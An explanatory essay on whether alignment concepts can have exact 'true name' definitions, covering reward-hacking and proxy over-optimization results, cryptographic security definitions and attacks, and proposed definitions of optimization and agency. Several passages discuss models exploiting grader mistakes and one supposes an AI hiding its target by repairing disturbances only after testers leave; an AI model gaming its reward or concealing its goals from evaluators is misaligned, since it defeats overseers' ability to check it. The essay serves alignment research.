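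Only some restrictions on the set of policies therefore help. Considering only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score doesn't help, nor does considering only policies that are almost free of randomness, because both sets still contain small regions with room to move in every direction. If the set of policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing the true reward until the first pair of policies becomes tied. The result is of limited practical use because the construction starts from the true reward, which developers don't have.

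The theorem is also much stricter than safety requires. A single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if their difference in value is tiny or no training process would find them. Skalse and colleagues admit that it hardly matters if a dishwashing robot's reward undervalues a policy that would solve climate change. A proxy that is within ε of the true value for every policy will usually be hackable, but optimizing it loses at most 2ε.

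*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more forgiving definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy counts as hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what people usually mean by harm, and avoiding it seems achievable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under the paper's assumptions, its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense.

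### Leaving something out

Wentworth's bound and the results on tails treat error as a number attached to each option. In practice, a target often goes wrong because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world that has several attributes, all of which people value, and limited resources that force trade-offs between them. The proxy includes only some of the attributes. The paper proves that if optimization converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

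Their example is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because these are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four stand at 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still go higher, so the system keeps shifting resources until diversity and well-being are at zero and revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

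Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm can be arbitrarily large under a condition called compactness, which means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. This condition holds when each attribute brings diminishing benefits or growing costs. If compactness holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level.

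In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. Suppose a world has two good things, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and what matters is their total. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. This is a loss for a world that started with 3 of each, but a slight gain for one that started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the optimizer does harm. The guarantee of harm applies only if beauty can fall far below zero.

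Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest point. The total could be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. The optimizer would behave the same way and the loss would be just as real, but the condition would no longer hold.

Neth suggests a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse than they are now. The condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the earlier theorem already shows that omitted features go to their minimum, but it has the advantage that people can judge whether it is true. Most people would probably agree that no amount of advertising revenue makes up for a community with the lowest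 possible well-being. Neth also notes that the result concerns the long run and that the model does not show how soon the harm arrives.

In Neth's example, omitting a feature is also much worse than weighting it wrongly. Suppose the proxy includes both features but counts beauty double. Its optimum has *x* at about 2.74 and *y* at about 3.74, for a true total of 6.47. That is 0.17 below the best possible total, compared with a shortfall of 2.4 when beauty is left out. The gap is this large partly because costs in the example rise steeply, which makes extreme choices do badly. Still, a wrongly weighted feature counts toward the proxy, so the optimizer has some reason to protect it, unlike a feature that was omitted.

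### Measurements of over-optimization

The best-known measurements of this effect are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and his colleagues needed a true goal that they could check throughout training, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and then optimized a language model against each proxy. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then fell as optimization continued.

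For reinforcement learning, they described the gain in the gold score with the formula *d*(α − β log *d*), where *d* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. On this curve, the gain peaks at some distance and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The constants α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the gold score for sizes they had not fitted. The turning point is therefore sometimes predictable, contrary to what Maier and colleagues suggest, but it was predictable here because the experimenters had access to the gold score.

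Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without first learning a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that they over-optimize too, and that the 2022 formula fits their results well when another model's judgments of the answers replace the gold score. A different curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula may not mean much. The decline can also be sudden, as in experiments cited by Skalse and colleagues where the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

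These findings are puzzling under the theory of tails, which predicts no over-optimization if the errors of reward models are thin-tailed and independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved high score also tend to make an answer worse. They also say that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. The 2026 experiments by Højmark and colleagues give another reason to doubt independence. If a model learns to aim at whatever its grader rewards, it will target the grader's mistakes, so we can no longer treat them as random noise.

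### What has to be exact

Mathematically, a definition can still work if it is off by a few percent and weighs things somewhat wrongly. But it has to include everything that an optimizer could trade away, and it must not greatly overrate any bad outcome that the optimizer can reach. The second requirement becomes harder to meet as AI improves, because a more capable system can reach more outcomes. A definition that is good enough for one system may therefore fail for its successor.

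Testing can do little to check this requirement, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose researchers try a proxy on a million randomly chosen outcomes and find no serious mistakes. They can then be 95% confident that it badly overrates fewer than about three outcomes per million. But a system that searches a billion outcomes could still come across about 3,000 of them, and finding one is enough for it to go wrong. To rule them out, researchers need a proof of the kind Wentworth wants, based on how the definition is built.

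## Do cryptography and information theory show that such definitions exist?

Information theory has at least one definition that comes with a proof of this kind, mutual information, and Wentworth's case for true names relies heavily on it. In his radio example from *Why Agent Foundations?*, the engineers at first ensure only that the device's radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside it. An adversary later recovers information about the internal signals by using fourth-order statistics, which are averages of products of four measured values. Zero correlation was only a proxy for zero leakage. If the mutual information had been zero, the adversary could not have recovered anything.

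Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between two quantities. It is their covariance, E[*XY*] − E[*X*]E[*Y*], divided by the product of their standard deviations, where E stands for the average. Mutual information instead compares the probability of each pair of values with the probability that the pair would have if the two quantities were independent:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ].

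The unit is the bit, and the result is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent.

Suppose an internal signal *X* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the radio signal *Y* is *X*². The averages of *X* and of *XY* are both zero, so the correlation is zero. But *Y* reveals whether *X* is 0. In the formula, the logarithm is log₂ 3, or about 1.585, for the pair (0, 0), and log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585, for each of the pairs (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Each pair has a probability of one third, so the mutual information is the average of these values, about 0.918 bits. An adversary with a copy of the device to experiment on could discover the connection from a fourth-order statistic, because the average of *X*²*Y*² is 2/3 and would be 4/9 if the signals were independent.

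Zero mutual information holds up against an adversary because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. Whatever an adversary does to *Y*, the result *Z* satisfies *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*). Every filter, statistical test or future computer turns *Y* into some *Z*, so if *Y* contains no information about *X*, neither does *Z*, and the engineers don't have to foresee which method an adversary will use.

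### Perfect secrecy

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, applied the same idea to secrecy in a 1949 paper. An encryption scheme has perfect secrecy if, for every message *m* and every ciphertext *c*,

P(*M* = *m* | *C* = *c*) = P(*M* = *m*).

In other words, seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the odds of any message, which is the same as *I*(*M*;*C*) = 0.

The one-time pad meets this definition. The sender combines the message with an equally long random key using the XOR operation, which gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. For any message and any ciphertext of the same length, exactly one key turns one into the other. All keys are equally likely, so all ciphertexts are equally likely whatever the message was. An eavesdropper who tries every key will get every possible message of that length, and nothing in the ciphertext indicates which one was sent.

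Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as messages, because every message must remain possible after an eavesdropper sees the ciphertext, and each one needs its own key. Reusing a key is also unsafe, because XORing two ciphertexts made with the same key cancels the key and leaves a combination of the two messages. During the Second World War the Soviet Union issued duplicate pages of some pads, and American codebreakers later read at least parts of about 3,000 secret telegrams.

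Perfect secrecy limits what an eavesdropper can learn, but it doesn't prevent tampering. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order can flip bits of the ciphertext, which flips the same bits of the amount, without learning anything about it. The bank's customers presumably wanted protection from this too, so a definition can capture one thing people want exactly and still leave out another.

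### Can a real device reach zero?

Several commenters on Wentworth's post accepted the mathematics but doubted that engineers could use it. The reader who objected that no real device leaks exactly zero information added that nobody could confirm a zero leak either, because measurements are finite and chance alone makes independent signals look related. In their example, two fair coins are each tossed three times and both come up heads, heads, tails. If someone treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, the coins appear to share 0.918 bits of information.

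One commenter replied that people can design for mutual information even though it is difficult to calculate in general, just as programmers can avoid infinite loops even though nobody can decide in general whether a program will halt. The objector thought this comparison failed for physical systems, because a programmer can read the whole program, while an engineer has only a limited sample of a device's behavior, which many different mechanisms would fit. Another commenter found this too pessimistic, since engineers know a lot about how their hardware works and can add lead shielding until the signal is zero within some tolerance, at least if the adversary isn't too resourceful.

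The mathematics supports allowing a tolerance because, as with the 2ε bound for proxies, a leak close enough to zero is almost as good as none. Pinsker's inequality implies that a leak of *I* bits can raise an adversary's probability of guessing correctly by at most about √(0.35 × *I*), however much computing power they have. For a leak of a millionth of a bit, the increase is less than 0.0006.

For larger leaks this bound doesn't help, and the number of bits can be misleading. The computer scientist Geoffrey Smith showed this in 2009 by comparing two programs, described here for a random 128-bit secret. The first publishes the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise publishes the number 1. It leaks about 16.2 bits. The second always publishes the last 17 bits of the secret, so it leaks 17 bits. The first program is slightly safer by mutual information, but it reveals the whole secret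 one time in eight. An adversary who sees only the last 17 bits still has to guess the other 111, and the chance of doing so in one try is about 1 in 10³³.

Smith proposed measuring how much a leak improves the adversary's chance of guessing the secret in one try, on a logarithmic scale. By this measure, the divisibility program leaks about 125 bits and the other program leaks 17. Other measures would be better for an adversary who gets many guesses or needs only part of the secret. For a random key, mutual information is zero exactly when Smith's measure is zero, but the two measures can rank leaks differently. Zero mutual information therefore looks like a true name for leaking nothing, but the number of bits of mutual information is only a proxy for how bad a leak is, and an optimizer told to minimize that number would choose the divisibility program.

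Another commenter objected that two signals can each be independent of a secret and still reveal it together. Suppose the secret is a random bit *K*, the radio signal is an unrelated random bit *R*, and the device's electricity use is *K* XOR *R*. An adversary who records only one signal learns nothing about *K*, but one who records both can XOR them to recover it. Wentworth claimed only that the adversary would learn nothing from the radio, so this doesn't quite refute him. But it does mean that engineers who check one channel at a time can find zero leakage on every channel and still leak the secret. The mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together, has to be zero, and no theorem lists everything the adversary can observe.

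Another commenter thought that zero mutual information was the right target even if nobody could reach it. This seems correct, since an unreachable target can still be useful. Suppose an engineer speeds up an adding circuit, but more for some numbers than for others. Someone who knows the definition will ask whether the differences in timing could reveal the numbers to another part of the system. The definition therefore helps people find flaws, but this is much weaker than a guarantee that none are left.

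### Security as a game

Keys as long as the messages are impractical for most purposes, so most modern cryptography is designed to stop only adversaries with limited computing power. For a long time, cryptographers had no definition of security against such adversaries. They proposed a scheme, waited for someone to attack it, and patched it. Phillip Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, dates the change to 1982, when Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what encryption should achieve and then proved that a particular scheme achieved it.

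Their definition, semantic security, requires that whatever an efficient adversary can work out about a message from its ciphertext, they could also have worked out without it. An equivalent version takes the form of a game. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and hands over the ciphertext, and the adversary guesses which message it contains. The adversary's advantage is

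P(guesses message 1 when it is message 1) − P(guesses message 1 when it is message 2).

A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length *n*. Its advantage is negligible if, for every number *c*, it eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c* as *n* grows.

The game is deliberately made easy for the adversary, who picks the two messages and only has to tell their encryptions apart. This sets a high standard, and some schemes that look sound fail it. If anyone can encrypt, as in public-key systems, and the same message always produces the same ciphertext, the adversary can encrypt both messages and see which result matches. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to involve randomness, which is not obvious without the definition.

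Semantic security is much like a true name. It covers every efficient adversary, including those that use methods nobody has thought of, rather than listing attacks. Goldwasser and Micali later won the Turing Award. The blog post *Psst—It's The Definition* attributes the prize mostly to this definition rather than to any deep theorem, but concedes that the definition "needed some work" afterwards.

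Much of that work concerned what the adversary may do. In the original game they see only encryptions, but a real attacker can also send made-up ciphertexts to a server and watch how it reacts. By 1991 cryptographers had a stronger game that covers these chosen-ciphertext attacks. In it, the adversary may ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they are trying to read. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that such attacks were a practical concern by publishing one against SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic.

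SSL used RSA encryption and padded each message to begin with two fixed bytes. Some servers returned a particular error message if a decrypted text did not begin with those bytes. In RSA, anyone can multiply the ciphertext of a hidden message *m* by an encryption of any number *s* to get an encryption of their product. Whenever the server accepted the result, the attacker learned that the product lay in a narrow range, which ruled out some values of *m*. The attacker could recover *m* with about a million queries, without learning the private key.

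Meeting the 1982 definition does not protect a scheme against attacks of this type. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme meets that definition but fails the stronger one, because anyone can combine two of its ciphertexts into a valid encryption of a related message. The stronger definition was also less settled than people thought. *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) cites a 2009 paper that found several discrepancies in how researchers had been stating it.

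Rogaway had similar trouble with his own definition for protocols that give two parties a shared key. He and Mihir Bellare had required the adversary to make its attempt to recognize the key as the last move in the game. Charles Rackoff then showed that a protocol could meet this definition and still be unsafe for some uses of the key. Removing the restriction fixed the problem. Rogaway thinks first attempts at complex definitions will usually contain poor choices or bugs, but that this doesn't greatly reduce the value of a good definition.

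### What fails when a proven system breaks

Since these games limit the adversary to efficient methods, nearly every proof depends on assuming that some mathematical problem is hard. The proof shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a way to solve that problem. When a proven system breaks, the definition may have left something out, the problem may be easier than assumed, the real device may not match the model in the proof, or the proof may contain a mistake, as did several that Koblitz and Menezes discuss. Bleichenbacher's attack exposed a gap in the 1982 definition. The other kinds of failure leave the definition intact but are just as serious for people relying on the system.

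Security proofs for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, used a model that missed an attack. In a draft internet standard, Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2005) recommended changes to SSH. They had earlier proved, in that model, that these changes protected privacy and integrity against chosen-ciphertext attacks, among others. But *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) described an attack that recovered text from encrypted connections and also applied to a version of the protocol that the proofs had covered.

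The attack works because SSH encrypts the length of each packet. The receiver has to decrypt the start of a packet to find out how much data to wait for before it can check that the packet is genuine. An attacker can submit a captured block of ciphertext as the start of a new packet, then send more data a little at a time until the receiver reports an error. The amount of data sent by then reveals the number the receiver read as the length, which lets the attacker work out 32 bits of the original text. The attack recovers these bits with a probability of about 1 in 262,000, which is about 16,000 times better than guessing.

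This attack was impossible in the model behind the proofs, where each ciphertext arrived whole and the receiver decrypted it in one step. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, later proved another mode of SSH secure in a model where data arrives in pieces. Their repair included a new definition of security, so one could also call the old definition faulty, and it is not always clear whether the definition or the model is at fault.

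Bluetooth pairing is a clearer case. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve, and their owner checks that both screens show the same six-digit number. Yehuda Lindell's 2009 security proof treated this number as depending on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol it depended only on the first. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an attacker could replace the second coordinates with zero without changing the number on the screens. A quarter of the time, both devices then ended up with a key of zero, which the attacker knew.

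Rogaway points out that cryptography's standard model also ignores that real computation "takes time, uses power, and leaks radiation". So the usual security definitions leave out the radio signal in Wentworth's example. Koblitz and Menezes explain that attempts to deal with such leaks can backfire. A device that does more work for a 1 in its key than for a 0 can reveal the key through its power use. Designers can hide the difference by adding dummy steps, but an attacker who can cause a fault in the device can then tell which steps are dummies, because a fault in a dummy step doesn't change the output.

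HAWK's hardness assumption was at fault. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. It hides its secret in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. In the versions meant for real use, the lattice has more than a thousand dimensions. The public key gives lengths and angles within the grid but not its orientation. An attacker can try to forge signatures by working out how the disguised grid lines up with a simple standard one, which is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem.

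Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of this lattice could roughly halve the size of the problem, but they did not find a usable one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found one with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattices. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the attack was published in July 2026.

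Straznickas and Weis describe the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. HAWK's numbers are built from powers of a root of unity, ζ. Earlier attacks of this type all used the symmetry of complex conjugation, but the new attack uses the symmetry that replaces ζ with −ζ. The way the secret key changes under this replacement is one of the shortest vectors in another lattice, which anyone can compute from the public key and which has half as many dimensions as the original. An attacker who finds this vector can work back to a valid key.

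Straznickas and Weis prove that the attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Their less rigorous estimates are about 2⁸¹ and 2¹⁴⁶·⁵, which are closer to Anthropic's description of the attack as halving HAWK's key strength. They also recovered keys for HAWK-256, a small version intended as a challenge, in a few hours on a single server. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition on July 29 (*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, 2026).

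This attack showed that a problem was easier than expert reviewers had believed, though only for a particular kind of lattice. It did not reveal a mistake in the definition of a secure signature or in anyone's software. *Beyond LWE* (2026) attributes the weakness to the extra algebraic structure of HAWK's lattices, not to the isomorphism problem itself. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University that they had gone "one step too far" for efficiency. Larger keys would restore the security but make HAWK too inefficient to compete.

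HAWK is still secure in one sense, because the attack takes exponential time and so is not "efficient" by the definition that semantic security uses. Rogaway prefers what he calls concrete security, which gives the adversary's advantage for a given amount of computing and lets users decide what they can accept. HAWK's users would have needed the concrete figures, which were wrong.

There had been warnings about HAWK's assumptions. In 2024, other researchers broke one of the original assumptions by using a symmetry of the lattice, and the team changed the assumption to allow for it. In May 2026, participants in a mailing-list discussion, *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), quoted a statement that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" needed to be better understood. Separately, Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, found that HAWK lacked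 some additional properties claimed in its specification, because its signature-verification software barely checks the public keys it receives.

The one-time pad can't fail the way HAWK did, because perfect secrecy doesn't depend on anything being hard to compute. A definition that relies on limits to the adversary's abilities is only as reliable as people's estimates of those limits. In HAWK's case, an AI system overturned an estimate that had survived two years of expert review. This is a serious concern for true names, which are supposed to hold against optimizers much stronger than any that have tested them.

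### How far does the analogy go?

Cryptography shows that not every definition eventually breaks. Perfect secrecy has lasted since 1949, and strengthened versions of semantic security have guided the design of encryption for decades. It is less clear that alignment's concepts have equally good definitions to discover. Wentworth thinks true names should be easy to recognize because they show up in many places. Rogaway (2012) argues in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* that cryptographers invented their definitions and could have made different ones.

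His example is encryption with a shared key. In the late 1990s he thought the only reasonable way to define it was to adapt Goldwasser and Micali's approach. He later preferred a definition in which the algorithm uses no randomness of its own and must also detect tampering, because it leads to schemes that people are less likely to misuse. Both definitions are exact, and the choice between them depends on what users need.

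Some evidence also supports Wentworth's view. Goldwasser and Micali proved that their definition was equivalent to others that looked very different, as one would expect if it were more than a useful convention. Rogaway himself thinks that a good definition has a core idea that survives many changes in detail. So cryptography seems to provide stronger evidence that robust ideas exist than that uniquely correct formulas do.

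Rogaway also thinks the best way to judge a definition is to look back at what people did with it. Cryptographers had many years to do this, and attacks on real systems often showed them what they had missed. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance, if Wentworth is right that some failures will go unnoticed until it is too late. But Rogaway's experience suggests that definitions can help before anyone has proved anything. When the US National Security Agency proposed a scheme for combining secrecy with protection against tampering, he broke it in less than a day. He says he is not skilled at attacking things and credits his success to understanding the definition of what the scheme was supposed to do.

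The biggest difference from alignment is that security definitions are meant to keep a secret from an adversary, whereas alignment needs a system that acts in people's interests. A security definition only requires that what the adversary sees be independent of the secret, so it doesn't need to mention what the adversary wants or what the messages mean. Independence doesn't help with alignment, and maximizing the mutual information between a system's behavior and people's wishes wouldn't work either. A system that always did the opposite of what people wanted would have just as much mutual information with their wishes as one that always did what they wanted.

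A friendly system would make the task easier in one respect, because it would not search for loopholes in its instructions. But cryptographers write the honest parties' programs, so only the adversary's methods are unknown to them. AI developers train their systems without fully understanding the result, and they also need to find out whether a system is an honest party or an adversary. The analogy works better for narrower goals that involve hiding something from a system. For example, if developers want a model to be unable to tell a test from real use, they could define success with much the same game that Goldwasser and Micali used.

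Cryptographers also have the advantage of knowing what kind of object they are defining. Rogaway recommends settling this, including the object's inputs and outputs, before trying to define what makes it good. This is simple for encryption, because keys, messages and ciphertexts are all strings of bits. Researchers have no comparable agreement about what kind of mathematical object an agent or a goal is, and finding one inside a neural network is a separate problem.

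## What definitions of optimization and agency have been proposed, and do they hold up?

Researchers have proposed several definitions of optimizers and agents, and Wentworth suggests three ways to recognize a good one. First, people who start from different instances of a concept should arrive at the same formulation. Second, the formulation should have firm relations to other concepts, as force does to mass and acceleration. Such relations also help people find definitions, because heat is much easier to define once temperature has been defined. Third, proofs and experiments should show that whatever meets the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. *Why Agent Foundations?* calls this third check the "real acid test".

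### Hitting a small target

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from the idea that an optimizer brings about results that it prefers and that would otherwise be very unlikely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews measures of this kind, defines the optimization power of reaching an outcome *x* as

OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as *x*).

Here P is the default distribution over what would happen without the optimizer's action, and "good" means good by the optimizer's own preferences. If someone gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes, the default chance of doing at least that well was 2 in 8, which counts as 2 bits of optimization. A one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits.

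The formula applies equally well to a chess program, a person or natural selection, which counts in its favor. But it needs a preference ordering, and it is easy to make one up after seeing the outcome. If 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence, one could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits of optimization. In response, Yudkowsky proposes crediting a system with goals only if this shortens the whole description of events, including the description of the goals. A coin that always lands heads doesn't qualify, because "it always lands heads" is simpler than any account of what the coin wants.

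Yudkowsky accepts that this makes optimization depend partly on the observer. A mind that could predict a human brain in mechanical detail would not need to think of the person as wanting anything. This is awkward for alignment, because researchers who look inside a neural network are trying to understand it in that kind of detail. The better they understood its mechanism, the less reason they would have to call the network an optimizer.

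A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimizer than it seems. One commenter pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that no optimizer was involved, even though a result that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

Another commenter, writing about the 2023 review, imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first counts as vastly more optimization, although both are equally easy to press. By the same measure, someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home has enormous optimization power. A better default distribution might help, since it could make a taco more likely in Berkeley than in a desert, but then most of the difficulty lies in choosing the distribution. Working out what would happen without the optimizer also requires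 already knowing which part of the world is the optimizer.

Earlier in the same discussion, Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, had described Yudkowsky's formula as a measure of how much optimization there is, not a definition of it. Similarly, objects have length, but nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. Altair defines optimization as a system's state moving up some ordering.

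### Why utilities don't give a better measure

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes, so it gives the same result whether the second-best is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. A measure based on a utility function could account for this difference. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them or multiplying them all by a positive number must not change the measure.

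One attempt in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* counts utility upward from the worst outcome. It asks what share of the default expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the negative logarithm of that share. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, reaching the best scores 0.58 bits. Now add a fourth outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of happening. The score rises to 1.58 bits, almost exactly what Yudkowsky's formula gives, although nothing that can actually happen has changed. (The post describes the effect as pushing the score toward zero, but with this definition it moves toward Yudkowsky's.)

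A good measure of optimization should presumably change smoothly with the probabilities and utilities, and not depend on the zero or unit of the utility scale. It should be zero when expected utility stays at its default level, and higher for actions with higher expected utility. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two actions, it also seems natural for the score to be the average of the two actions' scores.

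Together, these conditions leave very little to discover. The averaging condition means that the measure is an average of scores for individual outcomes. Since it must also rank actions by expected utility, a standard theorem of decision theory implies that those scores are the utilities themselves, with a new zero and a new unit. One measure that satisfies all the conditions is

OP = (expected utility with the action − expected utility by default) / (*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₂)),

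where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two fixed outcomes, the first better than the second. This is just the gain in expected utility. The result doesn't rule out a more interesting choice of unit, one that depends on the default distribution in some subtle way, but it narrows the search a good deal.

Scott Garrabrant suggested dropping the averaging condition. His measure asks how far the default distribution *p* would have to move to reach an expected utility at least as high as the action's. For improvements, it is the smallest possible value of

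Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*) / *p*′(*x*) ]

among all distributions *p*′ that do at least that well. This satisfies the remaining conditions, but it has an odd consequence. If two outcomes are equally likely by default, raising the chance of the better one to 75% scores 0.21 bits, raising it to 99% scores 2.3 bits, and making it certain scores infinity. Someone who wants heads and turns a coin heads up by hand has therefore done infinitely much optimization, where Yudkowsky's formula would give 1 bit.

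### Recovering from disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization as the tendency of a whole physical system to end up in a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger "basin of attraction", even if something moves it to another point in the basin on the way. This definition doesn't require anyone to identify an optimizer first.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still reach the same answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong result. A team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint behaves similarly. If someone removes a few walls overnight, the builders replace them the next day.

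The definition also works well in several other cases. A tree qualifies, since it grows back after losing branches and can sprout a new trunk. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push. The researcher Daniel Filan noticed that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a small part of the space the water could otherwise occupy. Flint's definition excludes the bottle cap because the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

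Under Flint's definition, a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as optimization, but only weakly. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system more fragile in another way, because a tiny change to the robot's memory could stop it working or make it push the ball uphill. Flint calls the possibility of changing the target, as in the uphill case, retargetability. Wentworth's plan to redirect an AI's search toward a better target needs something close to this, but Flint's definition doesn't explain how to find the right change.

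Some of the other verdicts are less convincing. A program that wipes its memory also takes a huge number of starting states to a single final state, but this doesn't look much like optimization. The verdicts also depend on how one counts configurations. Flint says the universe as a whole hardly qualifies as optimizing, although it is heading toward maximum disorder, because nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. A different way of counting could make the target look much smaller.

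On its page *Defining optimization*, Altair's research group accepts that even very simple systems of this kind are optimizers and expects the more interesting ones to be agents. The group also notes that many physical systems eventually pass through all their possible states, so they may optimize only temporarily. It concludes that the field still has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

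The most serious gap for alignment is that Flint's definition does not specify which part of a system is the optimizer. Filan asked whether a person's liver is optimizing their bank balance, since their income would collapse without it. Flint thinks the question has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting. He may well be right about livers, but Wentworth wanted a definition that would let researchers look inside a trained system and find an optimizer with an unintended goal, which requires knowing which part to look at.

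Nobody seems to have tested Yudkowsky's or Flint's definition against a system that would benefit from evading it. Flint's looks easy to evade in principle. An AI that noticed testers disturbing its work could wait until they left to repair the damage, and so appear to have no target.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

Altair distinguishes agents from other optimizers by their need for a utility function. Suppose a system prefers E to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. This ordering is enough to recognize that the system's state is moving up it, but not to choose between a 70% chance of D with a 30% chance of B, and a 60% chance of E with a 40% chance of A. If the five outcomes are evenly spaced in value, the two gambles are equally good. An agent that faces uncertain outcomes needs to know how much better each one is than the others, but evolution and gradient descent do not need this information.

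*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any device could, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

They make this precise with causal diagrams. In their example, a mouse on slippery ice can go left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with a probability of 90%, and otherwise it is on the left. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse knows this, it should go left instead. The diagram therefore contains a second layer, in which each variable has a rule that determines how it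 depends on its causes. The mouse's move *D* is a decision, and finding the cheese *U* is its goal, if

1. the rule for *D* still responds to changes in the rule for *U* when nothing else depends on *U*, and
2. the rule for *D* stops responding when *D* no longer affects anything.

The first condition picks out what the mouse cares about for its own sake. The mouse's position on the ice fails it, because the mouse would lose interest in the ice if position had no effect on finding cheese. The second condition ensures that the mouse responds because its move makes a difference.

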